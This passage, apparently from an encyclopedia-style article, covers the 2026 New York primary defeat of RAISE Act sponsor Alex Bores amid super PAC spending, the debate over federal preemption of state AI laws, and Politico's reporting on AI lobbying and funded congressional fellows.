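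Bores lost the primary for New York's 12th congressional district on June 23, 2026. Outside groups spent $26 million on advertising, the second-highest total for a House primary in recent history, according to Yildirim. Leading the Future accounted for only part of that spending. The legal scholars Kevin Frazier and Alan Rozenshtein, who interviewed Bores for the podcast *Scaling Laws* (2026), noted that interest groups had given him considerable support as well as opposition.

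It is hard to say how much the super PAC contributed to Bores's defeat. His opponents included John F. Kennedy's grandson, and Manhattan voters had many concerns besides AI. But Leading the Future may not need to change many votes to discourage bills like the RAISE Act in other states. Legislators considering such a bill now know that sponsoring it can bring millions of dollars of hostile advertising, whether or not the ads decided the Manhattan race.

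### The arguments for and against preemption

Trump's main argument is about China. At an investment forum in November 2025, he said the United States could not do what it had to do if every state had a right to approve AI. The administration has also complained of a patchwork of state rules, a reasonable worry for a small company that can't afford lawyers in fifty states. Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, argued in *AFPI Applauds Trump Administration Call for Federal AI Framework* (2025) that some states want to "mandate ideological outcomes" in AI systems and that Congress should set a national standard instead.

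Opponents reply that Congress has not set one. Bores called the states "laboratories of democracy" in a 2024 StateScoop article about the task force's launch, which NewDEAL reposted as *New AI task force convenes state and local officials*. He meant that states can try out rules and the federal government can adopt the ones that work. The groups behind the November 2025 letter wanted both federal protections and state laws.

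The history of the RAISE Act complicates both arguments. After Hochul rewrote it to match California's law, developers faced nearly the same duties in both states, so the patchwork was less of a problem for frontier models than the administration suggested. But two states with nearly the same law are also a poor laboratory for comparing policies. The patchwork argument is stronger where state laws differ.

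A federal bill that overrode state laws could still satisfy many AI safety advocates if it set demanding safety rules, but a moratorium on state laws without federal safety rules would satisfy almost none. Congress could also set minimum standards and let states go further, a compromise common in environmental and consumer law. This would do little for companies that want a single set of rules.

### Other Politico reporting on AI lobbying

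Bordelon has done much of Politico's reporting on who pays for influence over AI policy, and by June 2026 POLITICO Pro's *AI and Tech State of Play* (2026) listed him as its "AI and Tech Influence Reporter." In 2023 and 2024 he investigated how Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded largely by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, paid for AI policy fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies. He also reported critics' fears that the network was steering lawmakers' attention toward speculative dangers. The main objection to his reporting was that many outside organizations pay for fellows in Washington, and that he had made an ordinary practice look like a takeover.

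By 2024, Politico was reporting that the advantage had shifted to opponents of strict AI rules. *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand* described their loose campaign, led by IBM and Meta and joined by the chipmaker Nvidia, Andreessen Horowitz and the libertarian billionaire Charles Koch. Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat who had said in 2023 that advanced AI "freaked" him out, told Politico that he would need to know what the threat was before he legislated.

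A search found no other Politico articles by Mak on federal AI bills, lobbying or the two camps. The subscriber archive may well contain some, since Mak was on the technology team by November 2025 and Congress debated AI for most of the following year.
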